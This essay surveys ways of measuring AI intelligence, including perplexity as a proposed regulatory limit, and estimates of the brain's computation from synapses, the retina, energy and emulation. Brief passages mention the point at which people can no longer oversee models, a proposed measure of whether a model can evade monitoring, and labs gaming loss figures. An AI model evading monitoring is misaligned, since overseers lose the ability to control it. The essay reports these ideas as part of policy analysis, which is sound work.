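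A more practical objection is that the definition gives almost no weight to any one job like running a company or designing a drug, because simulating it takes a very long program. This is true even if that job is the only one the AI's owner cares about. The definition shows that general intelligence can be put in mathematical terms, but forecasters can't use it to measure anything.

### Does intelligence come in amounts?

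Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that the search for a scale rests on the unproven assumption that intelligence is a quantity. The argument starts from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be both put in order and added together. Length qualifies, since two one-metre rods end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Michell thought psychologists had invented tests that produce numbers but skipped the separate task of showing that the attributes they tested have this structure.

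Brock's main example is IQ. An IQ measures how far a person is from a group's average, and it has no zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. On this view, Altman's rule has no clear meaning, because "linearly increasing intelligence" requires a scale with equal steps, and nobody has shown that the intelligence scale has them.

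Brock takes the psychologist Charles Spearman's work as the serious reply. In 1904 Spearman noticed that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and inferred a single underlying factor. AI models show a similar pattern, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* extracts such a factor from models' results on many tests and uses it as one of its general scores. This is a good reason to expect a model with a higher score to do better on a new test, but it doesn't show that intelligence can be added up.

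Chess ratings come closer to Michell's standard. If Ann wins three points from Bob for every point she loses, and Bob does the same against Carol, the Elo formula predicts that Ann will win 3 × 3 = 9 points from Carol for every point she loses. This is roughly true in real games, though weak players do a little better against very strong ones than the formula predicts. So the claim that an ability has equal steps can be tested, and it mostly holds for one game, chess.

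A single scale is much less likely to work for intelligence as a whole, because AIs have such uneven abilities. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 at understanding pictures, while model B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, B is ahead by 65 to 60. If mathematics counts double, A is ahead by 70 to 63. Both the order of the models and the distance between them depend on the weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler" has the same weakness, since no schoolchild knows as much as GPT-4 or makes the same mistakes.

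Brock's argument rules out "ten times as intelligent", but both ways of measuring an AI's advantage can avoid that phrase. A threshold requires only a ranking. We can say that diamond scratches glass without knowing how much harder it is, and that an AI beats every chemist at chemistry without saying by how much. Good's "far surpass" and Chalmers's comparison with a mouse are exceptions, because they depend on the size of the gap. A headcount of workers or operations doesn't require measuring amounts of intelligence either, unless we want to convert one better worker into a number of ordinary ones.

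### Perplexity as a limit

Policymakers may have to set limits on AI before there is a theory of intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using perplexity, among other measurements, to set those limits. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict a huge body of text, and that most other methods only harness that intelligence.

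Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how far AI may exceed people. Constantin reports that, under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and later limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The commentator Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

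The proposal fits the threshold view, with the threshold at the point where oversight fails. That point is hard to find on the perplexity scale. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity also doesn't measure how an AI compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, so on this measure AI overtook humans years ago.

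Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in December 2026 with evidence that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, in which the capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
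| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between them. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but that a model with a high loss may be too. Similarly, loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became far more useful.

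Labs could also manipulate the measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a lab could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that a model's loss looked worse although the model was no weaker. Even labs that don't cheat get different numbers because they divide text into tokens differently. A passage with a total loss of 90 has a loss of 0.90 per token if it is divided into 100 tokens, and 1.00 if it is divided into 90. A shared test that measured loss per character would solve the token problem but would not prevent manipulation.

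Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on the first stage of training would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would still have labs share their losses, but would add three measures: a finished model's overall ability, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two suit a threshold. The third is a multiple that Brock could accept, because a lab that does two months' research in one month is working twice as fast, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

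## Estimating the brain's computation from its neurons and synapses

Converting a fleet of chips into an equivalent number of people requires an estimate of the brain's computation, though measuring how much AI speeds up a lab's research does not. The usual estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts to find out whether such figures are reasonable. The resulting report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, published by the funder then called Open Philanthropy, remains one of the most detailed estimates.

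### Enough, the minimum and the equivalent

"How much computing power matches a human brain?" can mean three different things:

- How much would be enough to do everything the brain does?
- What is the least that could do it?
- How much is the brain equivalent to?

Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is steel. The builders might work out how many bricks could do the job of each steel part and learn that 100,000 bricks are enough. They wouldn't learn the minimum, because a cleverer design might need only 20,000. They also couldn't say how many bricks the steel bridge "is equivalent to" without knowing whether that means the same strength, the same weight or something else.

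We can estimate how many operations would do the work of each of the brain's neurons and synapses. This can tell us how much computing power is enough to match the brain, but not how much less a better design would need. "Equivalent" computing power could mean the amount needed to do the brain's tasks in any way at all, in a brain-like way, or with software that engineers could realistically find, and each meaning would give a different number.

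If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do one brain's work, a data centre with 10^20 FLOP/s could do the work of 100,000 brains, or more if better software needed less computing power. But somebody has to create the software first, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate how hard this would be. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

### Counting the signals

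A neuron receives signals from other neurons at contacts called synapses. Most of these are on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the body of the cell. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the neuron's voltage, and if the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. It then sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to the synapses it forms on other neurons. The cost of imitating all these signals is

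synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses altogether.

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but on average they fire much less often, because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the human cortex have enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. Electrodes often record higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

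This choice explains much of the difference from older estimates. In 1998 Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

operations a second. With Carlsmith's rates, the same calculation gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

The number of operations per signal is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a signal adds the strength of its synapse to the neuron's voltage, which takes one addition that doesn't have to be very precise. Thomas Bartol and colleagues found in 2015 that synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, vary enough in size to store at least 4.7 bits each. Mohammad Samavat and colleagues obtained 4.1 to 4.6 bits with a different method in 2024. An 8-bit number would be more than enough for either estimate.

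Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal in case the simple model leaves out something important. For example, a signal's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that calculating this takes 40 operations.

### Firing and learning

Working out whether each neuron fires also takes computation. Models of this usually update every neuron many times a second, even when no signals arrive, so the cost can be as high as for the synapses although there are thousands of times fewer neurons. Carlsmith considers three levels of detail:

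- The rule in many artificial neural networks passes on the sum of a neuron's inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. At one operation every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s.
- A model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons with 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, describes how ions flow through the cell's membrane. It takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the brain's tasks require.

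Brains also learn while they work, mainly by changing the strengths of their synapses. The simplest rules for modeling this take about 3 to 5 operations per change. Nobody knows which rule the brain uses, but many of the processes involved are slow, so a model may not need to calculate them often. Carlsmith again budgets 1 to 100 operations per signal.

In the table, the low and high columns use the ends of Carlsmith's ranges, and the middle column uses values about halfway between them in orders of magnitude:

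| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for signals | 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 | 10^17 |
| FLOP/s for firing | 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| FLOP/s for learning | 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 | 10^17 |
| Total FLOP/s | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, rounded to the nearest order of magnitude. An estimate reaches the low end only if every input is at its lowest value, and the high end only if every input is at its highest.

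The count leaves out other ways brain cells affect one another. Glia, for instance, are about as numerous as neurons, and some respond to and influence signals at synapses. Carlsmith expects them to add little to the total, partly because a glial cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Other chemical signals affect behaviour greatly, but most are slow and act on whole groups of cells, so imitating them should take relatively little computation.

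Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent. These are the personal judgments of a philosopher by training, who stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. "More likely than not" means only a probability above 50 per cent, so someone could accept the first conclusion and still think there was a 45 per cent chance that 10^15 was too little.

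### What dendrites add

The least certain input to this estimate is the number of operations per signal, which depends on how much processing happens inside each neuron. Dendrites process signals as well as carrying them to the cell body, which simple models leave out. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) compares some dendrites to logical AND gates. These dendrites contain many NMDA receptors, molecules that let in much more current when the surrounding part of the dendrite is already active. Several signals that arrive close together can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

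Too much input at once can also stop a dendrite from producing a spike of its own, so it may respond to either of two inputs but not to both. This is the logical operation XOR, which a single standard artificial neuron can't compute but a network of three can. XOR therefore shows that real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, but not that they are thousands of times more complicated.

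Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested a reason why dendrites may add little to the cost. They branch like a tree, so the number of places where they can transform a sum of signals can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that each addition takes 1 operation, and that each transformation takes 10. If the dendrites do nothing, one update costs

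1,000 + 10 = 1,010

operations. If the neuron has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the result before the cell body combines them, an update costs

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

operations, or 11 per cent more. Even with a separate branch for every input, the cost would rise only about elevenfold.

This argument's weakness is that it compares operations per update, while the synapse-based estimate counts operations only when signals arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one signal a second gets about one signal per millisecond, which may require only one operation. If 100 branches also needed recalculating every millisecond, the total could be hundreds of times higher.

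### Copying one neuron with a network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure a neuron's complexity directly. They sent random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from the same signals, millisecond by millisecond.

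Accurate predictions required a network with five to eight layers. Carlsmith describes one with seven layers, each 128 units wide. Given one millisecond in which the simulated neuron fired and another in which it didn't, this network gave the first a higher chance of a spike 99 per cent of the time. Most of the difficulty came from the special effects of NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed these effects from the simulation, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

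The seven-layer network takes a lot of computation. At each millisecond, its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over the last 35 milliseconds, and each of the other six layers does the same with the outputs of the layer before. This takes

(1,278 × 35 × 128) + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9 million

multiplications, each followed by an addition. Carlsmith rounds this to 10 million, which makes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 neurons. A neuron that receives 1,000 signals a second would need 20 million operations for each of them, compared with Carlsmith's maximum of 100.

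There are two good reasons to reduce this total. One is that most of the brain's neurons are not like the one in the experiment. Herculano-Houzel counted about 86 billion neurons, only about 16 billion of them in the cortex. Most of the rest are tiny cells in the cerebellum, which typically have only a handful of inputs. If we count the network's computation only for cortical neurons, the total falls to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and many of those neurons are also smaller than the one Beniaguev and his colleagues studied.

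The other reason is that a much smaller network can do the same job. Beniaguev and his colleagues expected this, and they published their data so that others could look for one. Aaron Spieler and colleagues did so in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). They designed a model with slowly fading internal memories and a simple version of dendritic branches, and it matched the simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions. If each takes about two operations per millisecond, one neuron needs

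10,000 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s,

and 16 billion need about 3 × 10^17. This is a rough calculation, but it brings the result close to the top of Carlsmith's range without assuming that anything inside the neuron is unimportant.

### Predicting a neuron and using one

Even the smaller model may do much more computation than the neuron contributes to thinking. A neuron that takes a large network to predict can't necessarily do everything the network can. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which forecasters use supercomputers to predict but which couldn't do a supercomputer's other work.

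The computation needed also depends on what a model has to predict. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues modelled how often a simulated neuron fired, rather than the exact timing of each spike. A one-layer network explained 82 per cent of the variation in firing rate, and a two-layer network explained 94 per cent. So if only the rate matters, a small model does well, and most of the computation in larger networks goes towards getting the timing right. Timing clearly matters in some places, such as the circuits that owls use to locate sounds. But the brain is also noisy, and a system that depended on the exact timing of every spike would probably break down. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

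As a more direct test, Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed training a real neuron to do something useful that normally takes a large network, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high estimate. Christiano, who also advised on Carlsmith's project, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

### Newer evidence about single neurons

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) tested simple models on recordings of neurons from several species and brain regions. The models ignored any special effect of particular combinations of inputs. This made them equivalent to a standard kind of artificial neuron, which adds up its inputs and converts the sum into a probability of firing. They explained most of the variability in the neurons' activity. This is evidence for a low number of operations per signal, and it comes from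 brains rather than a simulation with random inputs. However, recordings of when neurons fire don't show everything that arrives at a neuron's synapses, and the unexplained part of its activity could be important.

Other work points the opposite way. In 2024 Ido Aizenbud and colleagues compared detailed simulations of human and rat neurons and found that the human ones were significantly harder for an artificial network to imitate, largely because of their bigger dendrites and stronger NMDA effects. Beniaguev's rat neuron may therefore understate the complexity of human neurons. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise argues that a cortical neuron is more than a biological version of an artificial one, because its branches keep inputs partly separate before they affect the cell's output, but it doesn't estimate how many operations this is equivalent to. It also notes that the complexity of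 AI models is in the connections between units instead of inside them. An AI could therefore use several simple units to do the work of one complicated neuron.

*Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) describes single neurons as complex but treats simple on-or-off units as a useful approximation, because the brain represents things with populations of neurons. If many neurons carry much the same information, a computer may not need to copy the details of each one.

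I would give Spieler's result the most weight because it uses the same data as the experiment behind the highest estimates but needs about a thousand times less computation. Together with Lynn's result, it suggests that 10^21 FLOP/s is much more than is needed, although neither result shows that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

### Byrnes and Cannell on why the brain may need less

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that even 10^15 is generous. He assumes 10^14 synapses. Others usually go up to 10^15 because large cortical neurons have thousands of synapses each, but most neurons are not of that kind. With Carlsmith's firing rates, 10^14 synapses give 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. At one operation per signal, he considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit on the computing power needed for an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

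Byrnes mainly argues that simulating a machine's parts takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes vastly longer. His example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing the console exactly took a computer that ran at about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, but looser imitations had already run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

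A similar calculation for a chip shows how large the difference can be. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, notes that a graphics chip of 2021 had about 10^10 transistors, of which about half switched in each cycle, 10^9 times a second. Somebody who didn't know what the chip was for might count

0.5 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 5 × 10^18

events a second, although the chip did only about 10^14 useful operations. Counting a brain's signals might overstate its useful work in the same way. But a transistor does far less than a synapse, which both stores a strength and applies it, so the brain is unlikely to have as large a gap.

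Byrnes would reduce the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of perhaps 100 because programmers could implement the brain's methods directly, but he admits that he doesn't justify that number. His argument is partly about the least computation that could do the brain's work, and it depends on someone discovering what the brain's methods are.

Cannell agrees that the brain's computation is modest but is less optimistic that the same work could be done with much less. He estimates that the brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.5 signals a second, for a total of 10^14 signals a second. He counts each signal as one to ten simple operations, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. He argues from the physics of computation that the brain is already close to the limits of what a device with its energy supply could do, so most of this computation is probably not wasted.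 Critics reply that even if the brain runs its own method extremely efficiently, a quite different method could need far fewer operations.

Cannell also objects that Byrnes's 10^14 operations are poorly suited to today's chips. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, but each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. A chip that represented the missing connections as zeros might have to handle 10^15 entries 100 times a second, or 10^17 operations a second, most of them multiplications by zero. Byrnes answers that an AI needn't copy the brain's wiring. Cannell is estimating the operations needed to run a brain-like network on unsuitable hardware, while Byrnes is estimating those needed to do what the brain achieves.

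### Why the brain may need far more

The computer scientist David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thinks learning takes much more computation than these estimates include. It may depend on changes inside each part of a neuron that happen within about 10 milliseconds. Dalrymple imagines about ten quantities that all affect one another and need updating 100 times a second, which makes 1,000 operations per synapse per second. With 10^14 synapses, the total is 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Dalrymple's estimate would be a lot lower for a brain that only had to use what it had already learned. An AI company can separate learning from use by training a model once and then running many copies that don't learn in this way.

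The highest of these estimates is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They start from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and add three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones. They then add two more because neurons compute all the time and not only when they fire. Counting only the spikes, they write, is like estimating the size of a file by counting its 1s and ignoring its 0s. The result is

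(10^15 to 10^16) × 10^3 × 10^2 = 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

The comparison with a file is a good one, since a neuron that stays silent may have done as much computation as one that fires. But Carlsmith's estimate for firing already counts 100 to 10,000 updates a second for every neuron, whether or not it fires. The two corrections also overlap, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base the first on Beniaguev's network, which has about 1,000 units and recalculates its output every millisecond. Using that network to measure a neuron's complexity therefore already counts the computation done while the neuron is silent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also describe the network's data as recordings from living tissue in a dish, but the data came from a simulation.

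They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the network: a synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and they doubt that evolution would have kept such complicated machinery just to store one number. Some of the machinery probably affects how signals pass through. But a synapse also has to build and repair itself, hold its strength steady for years while its molecules are replaced, and change that strength when the brain learns. A computer can store a number without doing most of this, so the number of proteins is a poor guide to how many operations a signal needs.

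Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80 per cent chance that an AGI will need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction, or roughly 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s. So even if their estimate for the brain is right, an AGI might need less computation than the brain, and the amount might fall within Carlsmith's range.

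## Estimating the brain's computation in other ways

A synapse count doesn't show how many operations each signal represents, so researchers have also tried other methods. These start from what a part of the brain achieves, how much energy the brain uses, how much its neurons communicate, or what it would take to copy the whole brain. Their results vary even more than estimates based on synapse counts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a review of published estimates, gives a range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of that spread arises because the estimates measure different things.

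### Scaling up from the retina

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, which processes an image before sending it to the brain. About a million ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve. Moravec treated each one as reporting edges and movement in its own small patch of the image. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. People can't tell separate images apart if they arrive faster than about ten a second, so he assumed ten detections a second for each cell:

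10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 a second = 10^9 calculations a second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, which Moravec rounded to 100,000. The whole brain then does

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 calculations a second.

This last step assumes that a gram of brain computes as much as a gram of retina. Carlsmith also tries scaling by other measures. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, so Moravec's figure for the retina's computation could give anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ, with Sarpeshkar's 20 times Moravec's.

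Moravec preferred to scale from the retina to the whole brain by weight and volume rather than by neuron count, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg preferred neuron count because the two tissues have such different structures. The rest of the brain also has more feedback between its cells than the retina and probably learns more, so it could take more computation to match. Moravec thought scaling from the retina was more likely to overestimate the brain's computation, because vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue.

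The figure for the retina itself is probably too low, because retinas also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that ganglion cells send when an animal's retina sees natural images. Carlsmith estimates that modeling a whole retina would take about 10^13 FLOP/s with a 2019 network based on salamander cells and 10^14 FLOP/s with a 2017 network based on primate cells. Scaling these estimates up in the same ways as Moravec's figure gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

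These higher numbers are weak evidence, because nobody has shown that the networks have to be so large. The computation per cell also depends on how many cells share a network. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts around ten cells, but only about 10^7 if it predicts 2,500. The network processes black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, yet it uses about twice as much computation as a program that recognises objects ten times a second in colour images with 20 times as many pixels. That program must also detect edges, and it does much else that no retina can do.

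### Comparing AI programs with parts of the brain

The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar comparison for other abilities in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He took AI programs that did one job about as well as people, guessed what share of the brain's activity the job takes up, and divided the program's computation by that share:

| Job | Program's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
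|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | 10^9 | At least 0.1% | At most 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

From several such comparisons, Drexler concluded that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".

The result depends on the assumed share, which is very hard to estimate. Carlsmith tries the method on an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten pictures a second. People still recognise objects in a wider range of conditions, so he multiplies this by 100 to allow for a better program. If the job takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, the whole brain needs

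(10^10 × 100) ÷ (0.01% to 0.1%) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

Other reasonable guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith admits that he made up several of these inputs. He suspects that the question may have no proper answer, just as there is no correct answer to what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

Brain regions don't divide their work as neatly as the method requires. In mice, the first area of the cortex to process vision also responds to the animal's movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. In recordings of 307 neurons from the same area in monkeys, what the animal saw explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons.

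The choice of job also affects the estimate. If the job were multiplying long numbers, which takes a person's full attention but only one operation on a chip, Drexler's method would imply that the brain does almost no computation. Recognising objects is a fairer test than translating Mandarin because evolution selected for object recognition. The problem shrinks as AI becomes more general. If one AI could do everything a person can, we could measure how much computing power is enough for human abilities by measuring how much the AI uses, without guessing what share of the brain it replaced.

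### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. For each bit, the minimum is

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The brain is at about 310 kelvin (37 °C), so the minimum is

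1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules,

and the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because it discards its inputs. A chip that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, can't recover the original numbers. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, so a computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could do at most 7 × 10^21 ÷ 8 ≈ 9 × 10^20 such operations a second. Real multiplication circuits also discard intermediate results, about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication in an efficient design, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 a second.

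But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing. A computer that kept the 58 along with the 81 could run the addition backwards, so it would have erased nothing. In principle a computer can do any calculation this way, with only a modest increase in time and memory. So using the limit to work out how much computing power is enough to match the brain requires two more assumptions: that a useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to do the work of such a step.

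Both are plausible, because a machine that avoided erasing bits would have to waste very little energy, and the brain seems to waste far more. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The brain runs on ATP, and 20 watts is enough for at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the ceiling at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments like this more persuasive than Landauer's limit itself.

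Comparing the brain with today's hardware is another way to judge the highest estimates. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic efficiency for AI chips in use. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is 50 times as efficient as those chips. If it does 10^21, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it may, it is 50 million times as efficient. This is physically possible, but it would be surprising in an organ that spends so much energy on each spike.

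Sharma, citing William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021), says that communication within the brain takes about 95 per cent of neural energy, leaving 5 per cent for anything like multiplying and adding. If computation uses 1 watt instead of 20, the ceiling on bit erasures drops to about 3.5 × 10^20 a second. But the split depends on what counts as communication. An estimate that included only spikes put their share at 17 per cent of the energy used in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses.

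### Traffic between neurons

Chips also spend much of their time and energy moving data, so some researchers compare brains with computers by how much they communicate. AI Impacts uses a supercomputer test that measures how quickly a machine can follow the links in a very large random network, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). If neurons are the points of the network and synapses are the links, each signal that crosses a synapse counts as following one link. On this basis, the brain's rate is between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

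Eight supercomputers followed an average of 1.7 billion links a second for every trillion FLOP/s they could do. If the brain has the same balance between communication and computation, the low end of its range corresponds to

(1.8 × 10^13) ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s

and the high end to 3.8 × 10^17. The range that AI Impacts published, 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17, is a little lower because it uses the supercomputers' median of 1.9 billion.

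This method is another version of the synapse count, not an independent check on it. It counts signals at synapses and allows about 590 operations for each (one trillion divided by 1.7 billion), where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 590 comes from how engineers happened to balance eight supercomputers. AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether brains have a similar balance, and the balance in computers has changed over the years.

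Christiano suggested comparing the brain with a single chip, Nvidia's V100, which does about 10^14 FLOP/s. By his rough estimate, the brain moves 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over longer distances. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If evolution and Nvidia were about equally good at balancing communication with computation, the brain should do no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s.

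We can also compare the brain and the chip by memory. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which would take roughly a byte to store, while the V100 holds 3 × 10^10 bytes. Storing all the synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would do 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Estimates based on the same brain and chip therefore differ by a factor of thousands, depending on which resource we compare.

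### Copying the whole brain

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity. The cost depends on how much detail the model includes. AI Impacts lists their figures for the three levels that participants in an expert workshop thought most plausible:

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | FLOP/s |
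|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and how its synapses pass on the signal | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents within each cell as well | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in the cells as well | 10^25 |

Copying a brain takes more computation than matching its abilities because an exact copy has to reproduce details that may not matter, as with Byrnes's games console. The extra computation grows at finer levels of detail. For example, programmers simulated every transistor of the 6502, a simple processor that ran at about 1 megahertz. On a computer a thousand times faster, the simulation ran at only a thousandth of the original speed, so it took about a million times as much computing as the original chip's clock speed would suggest.

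*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation that only produces the same outputs. It gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, says that large language models are in a sense brain simulators already. An employer who wants a report written doesn't need the worker's childhood memories, so the computing power required for an emulation is the wrong measure for counting how many workers a data centre could replace.

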